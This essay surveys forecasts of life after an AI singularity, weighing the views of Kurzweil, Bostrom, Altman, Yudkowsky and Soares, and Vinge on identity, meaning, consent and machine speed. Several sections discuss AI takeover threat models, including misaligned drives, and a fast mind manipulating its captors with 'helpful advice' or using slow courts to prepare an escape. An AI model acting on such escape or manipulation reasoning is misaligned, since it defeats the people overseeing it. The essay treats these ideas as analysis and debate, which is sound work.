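Kurzweil's first premise is that AI will soon let medicine extend people's lives faster than they age. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he estimates that a person who looks after her health loses eight months of remaining life for every year she lives, because medical progress adds back the other four. According to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said in a talk there that he expected progress to add back a full year in about 2032, at which point her remaining life expectancy would stop falling. He told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that he doesn't guarantee immortality, only that people won't age as they do now.

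The figure of four months per year looks too high. The life expectancy of a 65-year-old American rose by less than six years between 1950 and 2019, or about one month per year. AI could greatly speed this up, but anti-ageing drugs would need long trials because researchers have to wait to see whether people live longer.

His second premise is that brains can be extended. In the late 2030s, he expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect its outer layer wirelessly to artificial neurons in the cloud. He sees this as something people have been doing since they first used a stick as a tool, and he told Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans."

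The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, makes the strongest objection to the merger as a way of surviving. After enough changes, she argues, "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. Asking them afterwards wouldn't settle the question, because whoever woke up would remember being the original person and would say that everything went well, whether or not Schneider was right.

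Backups make the problem of personal identity harder. Nautilus's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book raises the question of who a person is if part of her identity is in the cloud and a company can restore her into a new body after a fatal accident. A company that can do this could also make two copies of her. The copies would lead different lives, so they could not both be the original person, and neither would have a better claim to be her.

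Kurzweil could answer that his merger is gradual and makes no copies. But Vinge's remark about connection speeds suggests a different difficulty. If the link to the cloud is slow, the artificial neurons are more like a brilliant assistant than a part of the person's mind, and she stays herself without understanding much more than she did. If the link is fast enough for her to think with all of them, and they make her mind a million times larger, her original brain is a millionth of the whole, and losing it would matter very little to the combined mind. So the merger may be able to give her greater understanding only by putting her identity at risk.

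Kurzweil's schedule is also a problem. He expects AI to pass human intelligence by 2029 and brain-extending robots to arrive in the late 2030s, so unenhanced people would share the world with more intelligent machines for most of a decade. If things went badly in those years, the merger would come too late to give people a say.

### Bostrom's solved world

Kurzweil expects abundance to leave people with one main struggle, for purpose and meaning. That struggle is the subject of *Deep Utopia*. Its premise is that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. According to Nick Bostrom's website, they then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and human nature can be reshaped.

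Hammerton (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being unnecessary. In "shallow redundancy", machines take all the jobs, but people can still raise their children, learn languages and keep fit. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use their leisure well would solve most of this problem. In "deep redundancy", tiny robots could also exercise your muscles while you slept, and an AI could edit a language into your brain. You might still enjoy running or studying, but you would no longer need to do either to get the result.

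Bostrom gives several reasons for optimism. Life could be so full of pleasure and beauty that people would accept some loss of meaning. AI could also set people challenges that used all their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose".

Chess supports this last idea. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, yet Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* reports that more people play than ever, and that one website has passed 150 million members. Players agree not to let the computer choose their moves. The same agreement would be harder to defend in a hospital, because a surgeon who operated by hand when a machine would do it better would be putting her patient at greater risk for the sake of her own sense of purpose. Artificial purpose therefore works best where failure hurts nobody else. Other purposes, such as keeping a promise to visit a friend, need a particular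 person, so no machine could take them over.

The hardest objection comes from theories of what makes a life meaningful. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which deeply redundant people could not do. Bostrom accepts that his utopia fails this test, but he asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, and offers his own theory, on which such a life can be meaningful. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but complains that Bostrom neither defends it systematically against its competitors nor says how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. The complaint is fair, because without that comparison Bostrom can't show whether life in his utopia would be better than a good life now.

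### Altman's families, games and lakes

Altman expects far less upheaval in everyday life, at least at first. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. Some people will probably "plug in" to computers, he wrote, but many will choose to live much as before.

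Altman's main premise is that people can get used to almost anything. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes future jobs will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines, because people care about what other people think and do, and don't care much about machines.

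In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a future where people still love their families and swim in lakes is a very low bar, since people did the same in 1000 BC. He is right, because both kings and slaves did these things, so we can't tell from the list who would hold power or how long people would live.

The history of work is also a weaker precedent than Altman suggests. During the industrial revolution, new jobs appeared over several generations, and they often went to farm workers' children rather than the workers themselves. If a change on that scale took six years instead of sixty, the same people would have to adapt several times. The new jobs existed because machines still couldn't do most things. If machines could do everything, the only work left would be work that people specifically wanted other people to do.

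Altman's account of a gentle transition depends on two conditions. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, meaning that they can reliably get AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term. Then superintelligence must become cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. If these conditions hold, a gentle transition is believable, but his essay doesn't show that they will. The alignment problem was still unsolved when Altman declared in July 2026 that the singularity had begun. He then told his interviewer that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "the next thing", according to Fortune (2026).

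### Yudkowsky and Soares on why nobody would survive

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky think that present methods cannot meet Altman's first condition. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the book's argument. Developers grow AI systems rather than designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, but they can't tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training shapes a system's behavior directly but its drives only indirectly. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. An AI trained to please people might likewise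 come to want something that only resembles human happiness, and would pursue it in its own way once it had the power.

People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, even though most of them wish orangutans well. A superintelligence that wanted the Earth's energy and materials could likewise destroy people without hating them, and would win any fight. Yudkowsky and Soares call this outcome an "easy call", although the steps leading to it are hard to predict, as in the Kasparov example. They want governments to ban research towards superintelligence, and Soares also argued for this in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025).

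Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, accepts that AI could be very dangerous but argues that the case for certain doom depends on a sudden leap in AI capability. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, developers can study each system, learn from its failures and apply the lessons to a slightly more capable one. She notes that the book gives the sudden leap two sentences and barely defends it. Yudkowsky has replied that his case doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

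I can't settle this from the shape of the curve alone. Even on a smooth curve, one system must be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can safely test it in a situation where it could win. The important question is how much it differs from the system before it. METR's measurements show fast but fairly regular progress, which favours Collier's view. However, recursive self-improvement could leave people only weeks to study each system.

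Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that engineers can do things evolution couldn't, such as pausing partway through to test and change the system. He also doubts that greater intelligence guarantees victory, since other AI systems might watch for signs of a takeover and new weapons might take a long time to invent. Sable, the book's fictional AI, can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, and its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus thought such carelessness unrealistic. A real model helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 and has not taken over, so that level of mathematical ability is evidently not enough for a takeover, though Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about far more capable systems.

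These objections seem strong enough to show that the book's title is too certain. Both reviewers accept that a serious risk remains, and anyone who gives extinction even a 10 per cent chance has to allow for that chance in the futures Kurzweil, Bostrom and Altman describe too.

### A day that lasts 2.7 years

People could also survive alongside benevolent machines and still have trouble taking part in events, because the machines might think much faster. Transistors switch far more quickly than brain cells fire, and Kraus reports the book's estimate that machines could in principle think thousands of times as fast as people. A mind running a thousand times as fast would do about 2.7 years of human thinking in one day.

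| What people do | Human time | Time for a mind 1,000 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a question | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Sleep for a night | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Hold a court hearing | 1 week | 19 years |
| Consult the public | 3 months | 250 years |
| Serve a term of office | 4 years | 4,000 years |

Speed alone doesn't make a mind wise. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would gain any human insight. It probably wouldn't. But a fast human-level mind could plan very thoroughly. Vinge imagined being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and was sure that over the years he could give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

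He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which fits his worry about the tape loop. A mind running at a million times human speed would live through more than 2,700 years in a day, so it would face the problems of immortality within a week.

Fast minds would still have to wait for physical work, so people could follow and influence the building of a power station far more easily than a negotiation between two machines.

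### Consent and politics across the gap

Consent normally requires that people know what they are agreeing to, have time to think about it, and can change their minds. If a machine that runs a thousand times as fast as a human mind makes one important decision an hour by its own clock, it makes 24,000 per human day. A person who spent a minute on each, for eight hours a day, could review 480 of them, or 2 per cent. She couldn't give meaningful consent to the rest one by one, and waiting for her would delay the machine by years on its own clock.

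People could still consent to general rules in advance, much as a patient signs instructions before an operation or a country adopts a constitution. The rules might list what the machine must never do and which decisions have to wait for people. American stock exchanges already have a similar rule, which stops all trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall by 7 per cent in a day, partly so that people can catch up with their computers. Rules for the machine would be hard to enforce. If a court needs a week to decide whether the machine has broken one, the machine has 19 years of thinking time to prepare its defence or escape.

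Voting would be no simpler. If every mind has one vote, a mind that can copy itself could win any election by making enough copies. If only humans vote, the fast minds would live under each elected government for 4,000 years of their own time, which looks unjust if they have interests that matter. A shared parliament would first have to decide what counts as one voter, and it might be impossible to count Vinge's merging minds.

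Vinge recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends didn't believe in it, because the weak have little to offer in return. But a fast mind might have a selfish reason to follow the rule if it expected faster minds to replace it and inherit its customs. A mind confident that it would always be the most powerful would not have that reason.

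Even a kind superintelligence might leave people without a say. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a leading AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He didn't like the idea but preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found that many people she met in San Francisco thought this way, though this is an impression from three weeks of living there, not a survey. Her essay makes clear something that Bostrom's and Altman's accounts leave vague, which is that a person can be healthy, rich and busy and still have almost no influence over her society.

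Some people would count human extinction as a success under certain conditions. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk calls the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, although he didn't say in the post whether people would still be around.

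### How fiction handles it

The SF Encyclopedia lists several ways to write fiction while accepting Vinge's view that the world after the singularity can't be described. Some novelists stop before the event and write about the strain as it approaches, as David Marusek does in *Counting Heads* (2005).

Others tell the story through people who are left behind. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), a biological change transforms humanity, and the reader follows some of the people who are immune. The characters in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) can copy their minds into computers and come back from the dead, but they stay recognisably human and watch from outside as machines rebuild the solar system into one vast computer. The characters in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) spend the singularity in suspended animation and come out to find that everyone else has gone, perhaps to some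 higher form of existence.

Another solution is to slow the machines down or get rid of them. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set long after a revolt that ended with a ban on AI. In another series, Herbert invented a Bureau of Sabotage, whose job is to stop a computerised government from moving too fast for its citizens. Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after computers stopped improving, as he explains in his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005).

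How a story deals with the singularity determines which kinds of survival it can examine. People left behind are alive and unchanged, but they don't understand what is happening. People who sleep through it don't understand it either, and they have no say in it because it is over when they wake. People stay alive and unchanged, understand what is happening and have a say in it only in the slowed-down worlds, because the singularity doesn't happen there.

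### Why these are not forecasts

Novels also have a bias that affects the serious accounts. A story about life after the singularity needs a character, preferably one readers can recognise. Novelists therefore write too few stories about futures with no people, or with people too strange to follow, and readers may come to think these futures less likely than they are.

*Deep Utopia* assumes that everything has gone right and asks what people would then do all day, without predicting that this will happen. Altman's essay depends on two conditions that nobody has yet met. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Soares present their accounts as predictions, but each account depends on a series of claims that nobody can check in advance, and the chance that they are all true falls quickly as the series gets longer. If a future needs five independent things to happen and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance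 of that future is about 33 per cent.

The accounts are more useful for learning what people want. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) grants that nobody can imagine what a superintelligence would do. But he thinks people can imagine what they themselves would do, because they won't be very different if they survive and remain human. His method therefore fits Altman's world well but Kurzweil's poorly, because people in Kurzweil's world become very different.

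Bostrom compares thinking about life after the singularity to a particle accelerator, in which extreme conditions reveal what ordinary things are made of. For example, someone might be offered 1,400 healthy years on condition that a kind and competent machine makes every public decision. If she refuses, she values having a say for its own sake, not only because it helps protect her from bad governments. Mathematicians already face a smaller version of this choice in 2026, since a machine can give them the answer to a problem they had hoped to solve themselves.
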